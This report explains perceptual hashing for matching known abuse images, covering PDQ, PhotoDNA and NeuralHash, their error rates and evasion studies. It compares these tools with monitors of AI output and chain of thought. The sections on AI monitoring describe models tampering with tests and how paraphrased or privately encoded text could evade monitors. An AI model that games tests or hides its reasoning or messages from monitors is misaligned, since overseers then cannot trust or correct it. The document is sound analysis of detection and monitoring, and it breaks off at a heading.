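# What the evasion of platform copy-matching suggests about monitors of AI output

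## How platforms match copies, and how AI outputs are monitored

Much of the banned material that people upload to online platforms, such as abuse photographs and terrorist videos, has been uploaded before, often in a slightly different form. No company employs enough reviewers to look at everything, so platforms keep lists of items that someone has already judged to be banned, and software compares each upload with the list. Microsoft and Dartmouth College built one of the oldest of these tools, PhotoDNA, in 2009, according to *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a technical paper by Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator. For new items, platforms use classifiers, which are programs that have learned from examples what banned content tends to look like.

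Companies that develop AI models face a similar problem. They want to catch dangerous answers, or signs that a model is misbehaving, in far more text than people can read, so they too rely on automated monitors. These monitors are much newer than platform filters, which people have been altering content to evade for many years. Platforms' experience with evasion is a guide to AI monitoring only if both kinds of detector fail for the same reasons, which depends on how each works.

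### Why exact matching misses so much

Platforms mostly match files against codes, without holding the banned files themselves. In many countries it is an offence to possess child abuse images. Organisations with legal protection, such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the US and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, usually keep the images and give platforms a list of hashes, according to *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a critique by fourteen security researchers of scanning on people's own devices. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. The same program always computes the same code from the same file, so a platform can recognise a picture it has never stored.

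The oldest kind is the cryptographic hash, such as MD5 or SHA-256. Changing one bit of the file produces a code that looks nothing like the old one, a property that Chen, Gan and Yu (2024), in *Digital Fingerprinting on Multimedia*, call the avalanche effect. The functions are designed this way because people use them to check that a file hasn't been altered. The advantage for copy-matching is that two files with the same code are almost certainly identical, so an innocent picture has almost no chance of a match.

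When the cryptographic hashes of two files differ, a platform learns only that the files are not identical. A copy with one altered pixel fails to match, just as an entirely different photograph would, and files change constantly without anyone meaning to hide anything. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, tested matching tools on case files of the Australian Federal Police. They point out that watermarks and format changes are sometimes made by offenders and sometimes a by-product of the services people use to share files. Either way, the result is a near-duplicate, a copy that a person would recognise as the same content although the file has changed. A cryptographic hash cannot find such copies.

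### From a picture to a code

A perceptual hash is designed to avoid the avalanche effect. Similar pictures should get similar codes, so that the distance between two codes gives some indication of how similar the pictures are.

Ofcom gives a simplified example. The program turns the picture grey and shrinks it, which removes differences of colour and size that hardly matter to a viewer. It then divides the picture into a five-by-five grid and averages the brightness of each square. It compares each square with the average of all of them, writing one digit for "brighter" and the other for "darker". The resulting code of 25 binary digits roughly records which parts of the picture are light and which are dark. If someone saves the photograph at lower quality, the pixels change, but most squares stay on the same side of the average, so the code changes little.

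Real systems take the same steps with better features. PDQ, which Facebook (now Meta) released as free software in 2019, is a convenient example because its workings are public. The steps below follow pkg.go.dev's *PDQ* (2026), which documents an independent implementation of the algorithm.

1. Normalise. The program shrinks the picture to at most 512 by 512 pixels, converts it to grey, and smooths it down to a grid of 64 by 64.
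2. Extract features. A discrete cosine transform rewrites the grid as a sum of wave patterns, from broad swells of light and dark to fine ripples. PDQ keeps 256 numbers, the strengths of a 16 by 16 block of the broader patterns, and throws the fine detail away.
3. Produce the code. The program finds the median of the 256 numbers and writes a 1 for each number above it and a 0 for each of the others. That gives 256 bits.
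4. Measure distance. To compare an upload with an entry on the hash list, the program counts the positions at which the two codes differ. This count is the Hamming distance, and it runs from 0 to 256.
5. Apply the matching threshold, the largest distance that still counts as a match.

PDQ's code records a picture's broad patterns and ignores fine detail, so compression, which mainly damages fine detail, has little effect on it. Edits that rearrange the whole picture disturb the patterns the code records. The software can partly compensate by computing codes for all eight rotated and mirrored versions of a picture, though Dalins and colleagues warn that the extra codes slow down searches and raise the chance of a false match. They also call PDQ robust to "non-adversarially" altered images, a word they take from PDQ's developers. The developers therefore had accidental changes in mind, and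 the claim does not cover deliberate attempts to evade matching.

### What 31 bits out of 256 means

Meta recommends a threshold distance of 31 or less, according to its notes as reproduced in the pkg.go.dev documentation. Dalins and colleagues give the developers' figure as 30 or less. The discrepancy hardly matters, because a distance of exactly 31 is rare. Step 3 cuts at the median, so a picture of decent quality produces a code with as many 1s as 0s, and the distance between two such codes is always even.

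How strict is that? Suppose every bit were a fair coin, independent of all the others. Two unrelated pictures would then disagree in about 128 places, with a standard deviation of 8. A distance of 31 lies some twelve standard deviations below the average. To get the exact chance, count the ways in which two codes can differ in at most 31 places and divide by all the ways in which they can differ:

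P(distance ≤ 31) = [C(256,0) + C(256,1) + … + C(256,31)] / 2²⁵⁶ ≈ 2¹³³ / 2²⁵⁶ = 2⁻¹²³

Here C(256,k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of 256. The result is about one in 10³⁷. Allowing for the equal numbers of 1s and 0s changes the exponent by less than two. Under this model, a platform could compare every photograph ever taken with every entry on its list and should get no chance matches.

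The coin-toss model fits the distances between real photographs in the middle of the range but not at the low end. McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, measured PDQ distances for about 50 million random pairs of pictures from the photo site Flickr. The average distance was half the bits, as with coin tosses, and the standard deviation was 8.2 bits, close to the 8 expected from coins. But the closest pair differed in only 10 bits, whereas the closest of 50 million coin-toss pairs should differ in roughly 84.

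That pair may have been two versions of one photograph, since McKeown and Buchanan had removed only exact duplicates. But they also drew seven further samples of 12.5 million pairs, each from pictures that had all undergone the same edit, and in every sample the closest pair differed by at most 76 bits. If coin flips had set the bits, a pair that close would appear in fewer than one in a thousand such samples. In two of the seven, the edit had put the same border or watermark on every picture, which makes the codes more similar, but the other five had no shared border or watermark to explain the result.

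The likely explanation is that photographs resemble one another. They often have sky at the top or faces in the middle, and a picture's bits depend on each other because they all describe one scene. Dalins and colleagues found that certain bits leaned towards 1 or 0 within particular collections, most visibly in the child abuse material, and they suggest the cause is recurring compositions, like those in passport photos. Nearly blank pictures are even more prone to false matches, so PDQ computes a quality score from 0 to 100 that lets platforms discard codes scoring 49 or less. The figure of 2⁻¹²³ treats the bits as independent coin flips. It shows that 256 bits leave plenty of room to keep unrelated pictures apart, but a platform can only learn its real rate of false matches by measuring it on real pictures.

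### Moving the threshold

A detector can miss banned content (a false negative) or flag permitted content (a false positive). With a fixed hash and a fixed list, raising the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Every pair of codes that matches at a threshold of 31 also matches at 40, so raising the threshold from 31 to 40 loses no matches and adds the pairs whose distance is above 31 and at most 40. These include altered copies that the stricter rule missed and permitted pictures that happen to fall in the same range. The program can't distinguish between them because it measures only distance.

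Dalins and colleagues had this problem with cropped pictures. Even with the extra rotated and mirrored codes, they would have needed a threshold near 60 to catch such copies, and they expected that to produce more false positives. Under the coin model, going from 31 to 60 raises the chance of an accidental match from 2⁻¹²³ to about 2⁻⁵⁸, which is still tiny. But the model fails at this end of the range, so the low figure doesn't show that false positives would be rare.

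Even a small error rate matters when a platform makes so many comparisons. Facebook's *Goals and non-goals*, a page about its free matching software, gives design targets that include a list of 100 million PDQ codes and a rate of 1,000 pictures a second for a large installation. A platform running at that level would make more than 8 × 10¹⁵ comparisons a day. If one in 10¹⁵ went wrong, there would still be eight or nine false matches a day, and each might put somebody's private photograph in front of a reviewer.

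Ofcom notes that a platform may reasonably set its threshold to accept more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms, or the reverse, depending on what it is looking for. A better hash could reduce both kinds of error by separating altered copies more clearly from unrelated pictures. But Chen and colleagues say that a code that stays stable under small changes tends to be worse at telling different items apart.

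### Matching known items and judging new ones

Perceptual hashing gives each image a code that describes its layout. In Ofcom's example, two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may match, while two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not. The code does not record what an image depicts, so it cannot show whether the image contains abuse or terrorism. A person made that judgement earlier, when they looked at the original and put its code on the list of banned material.

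A classifier assesses each item afresh. Abelson and colleagues explain that a provider trains a model on examples of innocuous and banned content and runs it over uploads. Unlike a hash list, the model can flag new images of the type it was trained on. In 2021 they considered such models the best available way to filter video, and usually text. The output is typically a score, and the operator picks a cut-off, which again means trading misses against false alarms.

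People know less about a classifier's rule than about PDQ's. With PDQ, a platform can tell which entry an upload matched and how many bits differed between the two hashes. A classifier learns its rule from examples, and that rule may be cruder than its designers hoped. A text classifier trained on threats might respond to the threat itself, or largely to a few words that threats often contain. These two rules would give much the same verdicts on ordinary text, but different ones when somebody rewords a threat.

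### Monitors of AI output

An output monitor is a system that reads an AI model's answers or actions and flags or blocks some of them. It may be a small classifier trained for the job, or a general language model with written instructions about what to look for. If the AI model is acting as an agent, the monitor may read the commands it runs and the files it changes as well as its prose. Some monitors evaluate an answer together with the conversation that led to it. None of them has access to what a person does with the answer afterwards.

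Many current models also write out reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer or act. A CoT monitor is a system, usually another model, that reads this reasoning for signs of misconduct. It may detect a plan before the model carries it out, or when the final answer looks harmless. For example, a model asked to fix a program might instead tamper with the tests that check it. The finished work might pass inspection even though the tampering is plain from the reasoning. But a CoT monitor can read only what the model writes down, not its internal computation, and the written reasoning may be incomplete or misleading.

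Whether either kind of monitor catches a text depends largely on how that text differs from text it would have caught. A paraphrase expresses the same meaning in new wording and can be read without a key. For example, "The meeting has moved to Thursday" can be paraphrased as "They're now getting together on Thursday instead." An encoding is text rewritten by a rule or private code that a reader needs in order to recover the meaning. Some encodings, such as Morse code, are easy to recognize, but others look like ordinary text. If two colleagues have agreed that "the blue folder" stands for a certain bank account, their messages read as ordinary office talk.

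A program that matches exact wording misses both kinds of change, because each produces a string that isn't on the list. The distinction does matter for a reader, who will normally understand a paraphrase of any sentence they understand, but can't work out what the blue folder is from fluency alone.

### When the old failures should carry over

Abelson and colleagues argue that hash matching and trained classifiers have very similar security properties, since both take in content and return a verdict, and a knowledgeable adversary can evade either. They were writing about scanning on phones and computers, but their argument seems right as a general warning. It leaves open how hard the evasion is, and whether the altered content is still useful to the person who wanted it.

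Evasion means changing content so that a detector misses it while its meaning or use survives. PDQ leaves obvious room for this because it measures 256 bits about broad patterns of light, and an edit can change many of those bits while barely changing the picture a person sees. A monitor that understood text as well as its intended reader did would leave much less room for evasion, at least by paraphrase. Encoding the text would make evasion easier again, because the intended reader can decode it and the monitor may not be able to.

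The two settings also differ in who makes the change. On a platform, it is a person or a file-sharing service, which has no intentions. An AI monitor checks text from a model, which may be following a user's instructions, pursuing its own aim, or just writing in an unusual way. The query budget, which is the number of tries the evader gets at the detector, can differ just as widely.

The reasoning above suggests that failures of copy-matching predict failures of monitors meant to read for meaning when the monitor has actually learned surface wording, or when the meaning depends on a key it doesn't have. It gives much less reason to expect a capable monitor to fail on a plain paraphrase. Finding out how far a given monitor reads for meaning requires testing it on reworded or encoded text, because its design can't settle the question.

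## PhotoDNA and lists of known child abuse images

PhotoDNA, the tool that platforms use most widely to find known child abuse images, began as a specification written in 2008 by Microsoft, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) and Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (Diane Leblanc-Albarel and Bart Preneel, 2026) reprints its four requirements. The tool had to analyse a picture in under two milliseconds, wrongly flag no more than one picture in 50 billion, recognise at least 99% of abuse images, and neither extract nor share identifiable content.

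Microsoft and Farid had PhotoDNA ready in 2009. In a submission to German lawmakers, Microsoft said that it identifies duplicates of known abuse imagery. By 2023 more than 150 organisations were using it, according to a European Commission report that Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel quote. *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* notes that police also have it in forensic software such as Griffeye.

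Two of the 2008 requirements concern accuracy, and for years the published evidence suggested that PhotoDNA met both. The 2026 study disputes that. It used pictures that nobody had altered to fool a detector, so its results concern how well copy-matching works without deliberate evasion.

### From a report to a list entry

US companies that become aware of suspected child abuse images on their services must report them to NCMEC's CyberTipline. The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, and the reports from companies contained 61.8 million files. Analysts label the files by type of content and the apparent age of the children. Software then recognises these files when they come in again, leaving analysts more time for new material.

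Many of the files that companies send to NCMEC are repeats. In 2025 they sent 29.4 million images, of which 13.9 million were unique, and 26.3 million videos, of which 7.3 million were unique. Pictures of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions to NCMEC over twenty years. NCMEC uses software and staff judgement to separate unique images from repeats, so the 13.9 million may include altered copies of older pictures that nobody linked to the original.

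Analysts review each image or video at least three times before NCMEC adds it to the list it shares with companies. At the end of 2025 the list held more than 12.1 million hashes, and 78 companies had chosen to use it. Over 2,000 companies have registered to make reports. About 300 made at least one in 2025, and five of those made more than three quarters of the reports. In its *Data Insights*, NCMEC warns against using report totals to measure how common the crimes are, since they show only the level of reporting.

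Microsoft reports that in 2024 it scanned more than 9.6 billion images and videos on its email and messaging services worldwide, using PhotoDNA and the cryptographic hash MD5. It identified just over 26,000 as abuse material, or about one item in 370,000. Its analysts check the hashes that outside organisations supply before relying on them. The company also runs both tools on pictures uploaded to Bing's visual search and image creator. Across its hosted consumer services, such as OneDrive, Outlook and Xbox, it acted on 237,391 pieces of content in 2025, according to Microsoft's *Digital Safety Content Report*.

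In the European Union, companies scan private messages voluntarily, under a temporary exemption from privacy law. The exemption lapsed for some months in 2026, and lawmakers had restored it by August, as Júlia Tar reported in *As platforms escape EU legal limbo over CSAM rules, uncertainty still lurks* (2026). "CSAM" stands for child sexual abuse material. The exemption requires companies to publish yearly figures, including their false positives. These figures are useful for checking whether laboratory results hold in practice.

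### The 2026 study

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, of KU Leuven in Belgium, had no access to abuse images, so they used CelebA, a public collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, reasoning that abuse images often show faces. From it they made four more sets of the same size with different kinds of blurring, and added a set of pictures without people. Microsoft has never published PhotoDNA's algorithm, so they ran leaked software, which let them compute any picture's code but not see how the program produced it.

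Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel then compared every face's code with every other face's code. CelebA contains at least 4,629 images that they judged to be duplicates or so similar that their codes should match, and they counted any of these that failed to match as false negatives. They counted a false collision when two codes matched but the pictures looked different. They counted doubtful cases as correct matches, which favours the hash.

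A PhotoDNA code has 1,152 bits, which can be read as 144 numbers between 0 and 255. A program can measure the distance between two codes by subtracting them number by number, squaring the differences, adding the squares and taking the square root. At a distance of 150, corresponding numbers in the two codes typically differ by about 12.5, and at 175 by about 14.6. Microsoft doesn't disclose which distance measure or threshold it uses. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel took 150 and 175 from earlier research that recommended that range.

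They also tested NeuralHash, a 96-bit hash that Apple introduced in 2021 for a since-withdrawn plan to scan users' photographs. They counted only identical NeuralHash codes as matches. The results for faces without blurring were as follows.

| Hash and matching rule | Expected duplicates missed | False collisions | Images hashed before the first false collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA, distance up to 150 | 24.1% | 1 | about 131,000 (2¹⁷) |
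| PhotoDNA, distance up to 175 | 17.8% | 32 | about 25,000 (2¹⁴·⁶) |
| NeuralHash, identical codes | 64.7% | 12 | about 70,000 (2¹⁶·¹) |

Loosening PhotoDNA's threshold from 150 to 175 caught 294 of the duplicates it had missed but, as is usual with a looser threshold, also added 31 false matches.

Earlier evaluations were much more favourable. Martin Steinebach's 2023 analysis of PhotoDNA, as Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel summarise it, found that thresholds between 150 and 175 detected more than 99% of copies without any false matches. Steinebach found the first false match at a distance between 200 and 225, compared with 144 in the CelebA faces.

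### What counts as a duplicate

One study reported a miss rate of 24% and the other less than 1% at the same threshold, which suggests that they were measuring different things. The most likely difference is in how they defined a duplicate.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel give three examples of pairs that they expected to match: identical images, an image and a copy with a different colour filter, and images of a person in very similar poses. The filtered picture is a near-duplicate, because it is a changed copy of one photograph. But the pictures with similar poses can be separate photographs, taken a moment apart. A person would call them almost the same, and a platform would want to find both if they showed abuse. However, each list entry stands for one picture that an analyst has reviewed, and Microsoft presents PhotoDNA as a tool for finding duplicates of that picture, so failing to match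 the next frame in a series is more a limit of the list than a malfunction of the hash.

The study doesn't break down the 4,629 pairs, so it is unclear how many were close poses and how far this explains the result. PhotoDNA missed 1,123 of the pairs at threshold 150 and 829 at 175. If close poses made up a quarter of the total, they could account for every miss at the stricter threshold. If they were rare, PhotoDNA missed real copies much more often than the 2008 specification allowed. The measured miss rate could also be too low, because 4,629 is a minimum. Any similar pairs that Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel overlooked, and that PhotoDNA also failed to match, would raise it.

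The 24.1% is a fair measure of how often PhotoDNA fails to link pictures that people find nearly identical, but a poor estimate of how often a re-saved or resized copy escapes a hash list. Steinebach's 99% may be right for copies closer to their originals. We can't say the two figures conflict unless someone runs both kinds of pair through the same test and reports the results separately.

The same ambiguity applies to monitors of AI output. A miss rate for "harmful text that means the same thing" depends on who decided which texts mean the same thing and how strict they were.

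### NeuralHash and the trouble with faces

If the bits of a 96-bit code behave like independent coin tosses, the first accidental collision should come after about 2⁴⁸ pictures (roughly 280 trillion), the square root of the number of possible codes. Among the CelebA faces, the first collision came after about 70,000 pictures. The pictures without people produced no false collisions with either hash.

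Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced part of the difference to individual bits. In 30,000 pictures without people, each of the 96 bits was a 1 about half the time. In 30,000 faces, 30 of the bits were a 1 in less than 35% or more than 65% of pictures. This imbalance alone would bring the expected first collision down only to 2⁴³·⁵, so most of the remaining gap must come from bits that vary together. In the faces, about 14% of all pairs of bits agreed noticeably more or less often than expected by chance, compared with 0.2% in the other pictures. Dalins and colleagues suspected that shared composition caused PDQ's uneven bits, and it seems to have a much larger effect in portraits.

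Blurring made the results worse. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested it because people who share abuse images often blur faces to hide the abusers. With heavy blur, NeuralHash produced 270 false collisions, the first after about 3,100 pictures. When only the face was blurred, it missed 77.3% of the expected duplicates. But these tests compared blurred pictures with other blurred pictures, so they don't measure how often a blurred copy would fail to match its sharp original, which a platform with a hash list would need to know.

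The NeuralHash miss rates also overstate how often Apple's system would have missed a match. As Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel point out, Apple's published design accepted codes that were close to each other as well as identical ones. Counting those near matches would have recovered some of the missing 64.7% and added false collisions to the twelve already found, though nobody has measured how many of either.

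Apple changed the model on its Mac computers around the end of 2023 without explanation. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran the new version on the same faces and again found 12 false collisions in the unblurred set. For pictures with only the face blurred, the number of false collisions rose from 6 to 90.

Within weeks of Apple's announcement, Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021), a post by a computer-vision company, reported two natural collisions in NeuralHash, meaning pairs of images that matched although nobody had edited them to do so. Both pairs came from the public image collection ImageNet. The 2026 study is therefore not quite the first to show natural collisions, as it describes itself, but it adds a measure of how often they occur and evidence that their frequency depends heavily on what the pictures show.

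### One in 50 billion of what?

Farid repeated the specification's false-positive limit, "one in 50 billion", in written testimony to the US Congress in 2019, but as an estimate of how PhotoDNA performed. According to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, the testimony doesn't explain how the estimate was derived. The European Commission quoted the figure in 2023 as a result "based on testing". The conclusions of its *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025) again give the figure, as the rate that some tools achieve.

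Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel say that their results miss this target by many orders of magnitude. Whether they do depends on the unit. Comparing 202,599 pictures with one another takes

202,599 × 202,598 / 2 ≈ 20.5 billion comparisons.

At threshold 150, one of those comparisons produced a false collision. That is compatible with the official rate of one in 50 billion, at which a test of this size would still produce at least one false collision about a third of the time. The 32 collisions at threshold 175 are not compatible with it, since they amount to one in about 640 million comparisons, nearly eighty times the official rate.

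But the 2008 requirement was about misclassifying an image, which suggests an error rate per image, after the platform has compared it with the whole list. That is much harder to meet than the same rate per comparison, because an image checked against 12.1 million hashes has 12.1 million chances to match by accident. At one error in 20.5 billion comparisons, about one face in 1,700 would match by accident.

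It is hard to believe that false matches are anywhere near this common in practice. At that rate, Microsoft would have had to clear more than five million accidental matches in 2024 to find 26,000 real ones. The estimate may be too high because most of what people send by email or message isn't a portrait, and Microsoft may use a stricter threshold or a shorter list. It also rests on a single pair of pictures. Google's figures also suggest that false matches are rarer. The European Commission reports that Google's hash-matching flagged 1,834 items on the services concerned in 2024, and that human reviewers rejected ten of them, or 0.54%. The year before, they rejected 18 out of 1,576. Some of those matches will have come from exact hashes, which almost never produce false matches, so the error rate for PhotoDNA-style matching may be somewhat higher than the average.

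None of this shows that the rate per picture is one in 50 billion. In 2024, Microsoft reversed its decision on 22 out of 9.6 billion items, which is about a hundred times the specified rate. But the 22 can't all be assumed to be chance matches, because in some cases the hash may have correctly matched an image that was wrongly listed. Microsoft told the Commission that it had too little data to calculate an error rate.

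Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also project their findings to larger collections. They treat PhotoDNA as if it were a perfect hash with fewer bits, and choose the number of bits, n′, that would produce the collisions they saw. In a collection of N pictures, the share that matches at least one different picture is then

1 − (1 − 2^(−n′))^(N−1).

At threshold 150, where two pictures were involved in a collision, n′ is 34.2 bits out of the nominal 1,152. At threshold 175, it is 29.2 bits. For a collection of 100 million faces, the formula gives a false-match rate of 0.51% at threshold 150 and 16.1% at threshold 175. These rates grow with the collection, because each added picture gives the others one more to collide with. They apply to a collection of faces compared with itself, whereas a platform compares uploads with a list.

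As support, they cite Meta, which restored 0.12% of the items it had acted on in the EU in 2024 (1,800 out of 1.5 million), a rate they call consistent with their estimates. The agreement looks like a coincidence. Meta's rate is a share of flagged items, so it depends on how much real abuse material people upload and on whether users appeal. The study's percentages are shares of all pictures, so neither figure can confirm the other.

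### How companies and critics responded

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel told Apple and Microsoft about their findings before publishing. By their account, Apple reproduced all of the results, acknowledged the problems and was looking for solutions. Microsoft discussed the shortcomings with them, and they describe those discussions as constructive. They had worked from leaked PhotoDNA code, but they state that their results also hold for the version now in use.

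The findings quickly became part of a political debate. By 1 December 2026, 594 scientists had signed *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026), an open letter against an EU proposal to make the scanning exemption permanent. It calls the widely used perceptual hashes "considerably less precise and secure than originally claimed" and cites recent work on PhotoDNA. Leblanc-Albarel signed the letter and Preneel is a press contact for it, so it isn't independent confirmation of their study.

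The Canadian Centre for Child Protection answered this kind of criticism in its *EU academic letter response*, a reply to an earlier letter. The Centre objects that the critics never say what error rate they would accept. It points out that speed cameras and airport scanners also make mistakes, and that people build procedures around them so that a false alarm doesn't harm an innocent person.

That is a good answer on false positives, provided the procedures work. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel themselves accept that PhotoDNA at threshold 150 may be manageable with extensive human review and a way to appeal, though they worry about people who lose their accounts while they wait. Review can't catch false negatives, because reviewers don't see pictures that failed to match. The error ratios that companies gave the Commission cover only false positives. The public evidence on false negatives consists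 of laboratory tests like Steinebach's and the CelebA study, with miss rates ranging from under 1% to about a quarter.

### Pictures that no list contains

Even a perfect hash would detect only images that somebody has already found. A new photograph is not on the list until a person or another tool discovers it, an analyst judges it and a child-protection body distributes its hash, so checking against the list will not detect the first people to share it.

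Image generators produce new pictures without a camera. In 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse, 14% more than the year before, according to its *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). In October 2026 the IWF (2026) announced that it had found more AI-generated images in the first six months of the year than in all of 2025. Deeksha Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) gives the numbers as 6,310 for those six months and 4,512 for 2025. AI-generated material is still a relatively small part of what people report to the IWF, according to its *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026).

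NCMEC's figures are larger. It received 1.5 million reports in 2025 with some connection to generative AI, but more than 1.1 million of those came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images in data for training AI models. That is a different problem from people generating abuse images, and a hash list can help with it. Of the remaining reports, more than 182,000 concerned offenders who possessed AI-generated abuse images, made them or tried to make them. Since 2023 NCMEC has classified over 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated abuse material.

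Once a generated image is on a list, PhotoDNA should find copies of it as well as it finds copies of a photograph. But lists help when the same files keep circulating, and someone with a generator can make a new image instead of sharing an old one. NCMEC says offenders also use AI to alter existing abuse images. Whether an altered image still matches the original's entry will depend on how much of the layout survives.

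Google and the social app Yubo told the Commission that they use classifiers to find new abuse images. Discord has released a free tool built on CLIP, an OpenAI model that links pictures with written descriptions, and the Commission reports good results with both known and unknown images. Errors are a bigger problem with classifiers than with hash-matching. In 2024 Yubo's moderators took no action on 13% of the cases its software flagged, while Google's reviewers rejected 0.54% after hash-matching. The comparison is rough, because Yubo's figure includes conversations in which adults appeared to be grooming children.

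The scientists' letter says that nobody can yet build a detector of new abuse images with an error rate below a few percent. Child-protection groups may think that too pessimistic, but with so much traffic, even a lower error rate would produce many false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the 9.6 billion items that Microsoft scanned in 2024, its reviewers would have 96 million innocent pictures and videos to look through.

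## Apple's NeuralHash and the dispute over deliberate evasion

Nobody had altered the CelebA photographs to fool a detector. Someone who wants to get a banned picture past a hash can look for changes that greatly alter its code but leave the picture looking much the same. Security researchers disagree about how often this works. One group reported success on more than 99.9% of pictures, while another reported success on at most 1% for one of the same hashes. The question became important in practice in August 2021, when Apple proposed running copy-matching on its customers' own devices.

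### Apple's proposal and the rule of 30

Apple announced the plan on 5 August, according to New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple's Concerning Privacy Changes* (2021). Other companies match pictures on their servers after users upload them, but Apple wanted each phone or computer to check photos just before they went to iCloud Photos, its online storage service. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) describes how the device would hold an unreadable copy of a hash list, compute a NeuralHash code for each photo and attach an encrypted "safety voucher" recording whether the code matched the list. Neither the device nor its owner could read the result. Apple could read the vouchers only once an account had passed a set number of matches.

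In its threat review, Apple (2021) expected to set the match threshold at 30 initially. Apple's servers couldn't count an account's matches below that threshold. Once an account exceeded it, they could open the vouchers of the matching photos, each of which contained something like a low-resolution copy. A second, independent hash would check these copies against the list before Apple's staff reviewed them. If the staff confirmed that the copies showed abuse, Apple would disable the account and report it to NCMEC.

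Apple set the threshold at 30 matches to protect innocent users. It had compared 100 million ordinary photographs with a list made from NCMEC's collection and found three false matches. To be cautious, it assumed a much higher rate, one in a million, and chose a threshold that kept the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion. This calculation holds if false matches occur independently. At the assumed rate, someone with five million photos would get five false matches on average, and the chance of 30 or more would be about 3 in 100 trillion. But chance collisions were far more common among CelebA's faces than among pictures without people, so the risk for someone with many thousands of portraits may be higher than calculated.

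The same rule affects how many offenders the system misses. Suppose the hash fails on a quarter of copies at random. A person with 100 listed images would still produce about 75 matches, well above the required 30. A person with 35 would reach 30 only about one time in ten. Deliberate evasion is worse for the system because it can lower the match rate across a whole collection. If it worked on nine copies in ten, the person with 100 images would produce about ten matches, too few for Apple to learn anything about any of them.

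Apple set seven security and privacy requirements for the system, including that it must not falsely flag accounts, but none concerned listed images that escape detection. *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*, a post on the security blog Educated Guesswork, concluded that the whole design assumed that no one would seriously try to evade it. Apple would check only photos being uploaded to iCloud, so anyone worried about detection could turn iCloud Photos off. This is a fair defence of Apple's priorities, but it also means the proposal was never a serious test of whether a perceptual hash can withstand someone trying to evade it.

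### Extraction and withdrawal

NeuralHash was already on people's phones when Apple announced the plan. Schneier (2021), in *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered*, reported on 18 August that someone had found it in iOS 14.3, an earlier version of the iPhone's operating system. A programmer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar had worked out the algorithm and published a tool to convert it to a standard format. Another researcher, Cory Cornelius, used that work to make two different pictures with the same code. All this happened less than two weeks after the announcement.

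Apple replied that the extracted version was generic and not the final one for iCloud Photos, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021). It also pointed to human review and to the second hash, which would stay private on its servers. These were reasonable answers to the fear that someone might plant innocent-looking pictures that trigger false matches. They did not address evasion, because Apple would apply the second hash and human review only to photos that had already matched.

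Apple had delayed the launch by early September, and in December 2022 it told *Wired* that it had abandoned the plan, according to TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023). Apple gave its reasons in a 2023 letter to a child safety group. IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023) reports that the company feared scanning would create new weaknesses for data thieves to exploit, and that it could lead to bulk surveillance and to demands to search other encrypted messages. Evasion was not among the reported reasons. Because Apple never launched the system, there are no figures on how many people would have tried to evade it or succeeded.

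### What a detector on the phone gives away

Testing altered pictures against a platform's server is difficult because each attempt means uploading something illegal to a company that may report it and need not reveal whether the picture matched. *Squint Hard Enough* (Prokos, Fendley et al., 2023) describes how Microsoft and NCMEC added to this protection. Organisations had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to get PhotoDNA, and the terms of Microsoft's online matching service restricted access to the algorithm, the lists and the results of scans.

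Matching on the user's device removes much of that protection. Apple's cryptography hid whether a photo had matched the list, but an evader who already has a listed picture doesn't need that information. The software computes the hash of any picture, so the evader can measure how far an altered copy's hash has moved from the original's. The evader can repeat this in private as often as the computer allows, and each measurement is much more informative than a yes or no. A skilled enough evader can also take the software apart and learn how the hash works.

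Educated Guesswork named secrecy as the main countermeasure against evasion available to Apple. But Apple had promised that outside researchers could inspect the code and confirm that it searched only for listed abuse images, and serious efforts to conceal NeuralHash would have undercut that promise. A company that runs the matching on its own servers faces less of a conflict because, as Educated Guesswork pointed out in another post, it can keep the algorithm secret.

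Even a tool kept on servers won't stay secret indefinitely when many organisations need it. PhotoDNA dates from 2009, and in 2020 someone extracted a working copy from forensic software. Prokos and colleagues used that copy to test evasion. They measured distance by adding up the differences between the 144 numbers in two codes, and set a threshold of 1,800, an average difference of 12.5 per number. They altered a photograph of a boat so that its distance from the original passed 1,800 in one version and 4,000 in another, and the scene was still easy to recognise in both. They told Facebook and Microsoft about their results and didn't publish their attack code.

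*White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, March 2026) reported that an evader with full knowledge of PhotoDNA's design succeeds almost every time. The study also covered false matches. According to CyberInsider, Microsoft confirmed that at least some of the study's attacks affect the version of PhotoDNA now in use.

Secrecy therefore seems to have helped PhotoDNA, since it kept outsiders from running such tests for about a decade. But it is a poor thing to depend on, because a company can't make a leaked algorithm secret again. Replacing the algorithm would mean computing new codes for every image on the lists, which only the organisations that hold the originals can do. Keeping the design secret also helps little if people can still look up as many codes as they like, which is the situation the next study tested.

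### Over 99.9%, or at most 1%

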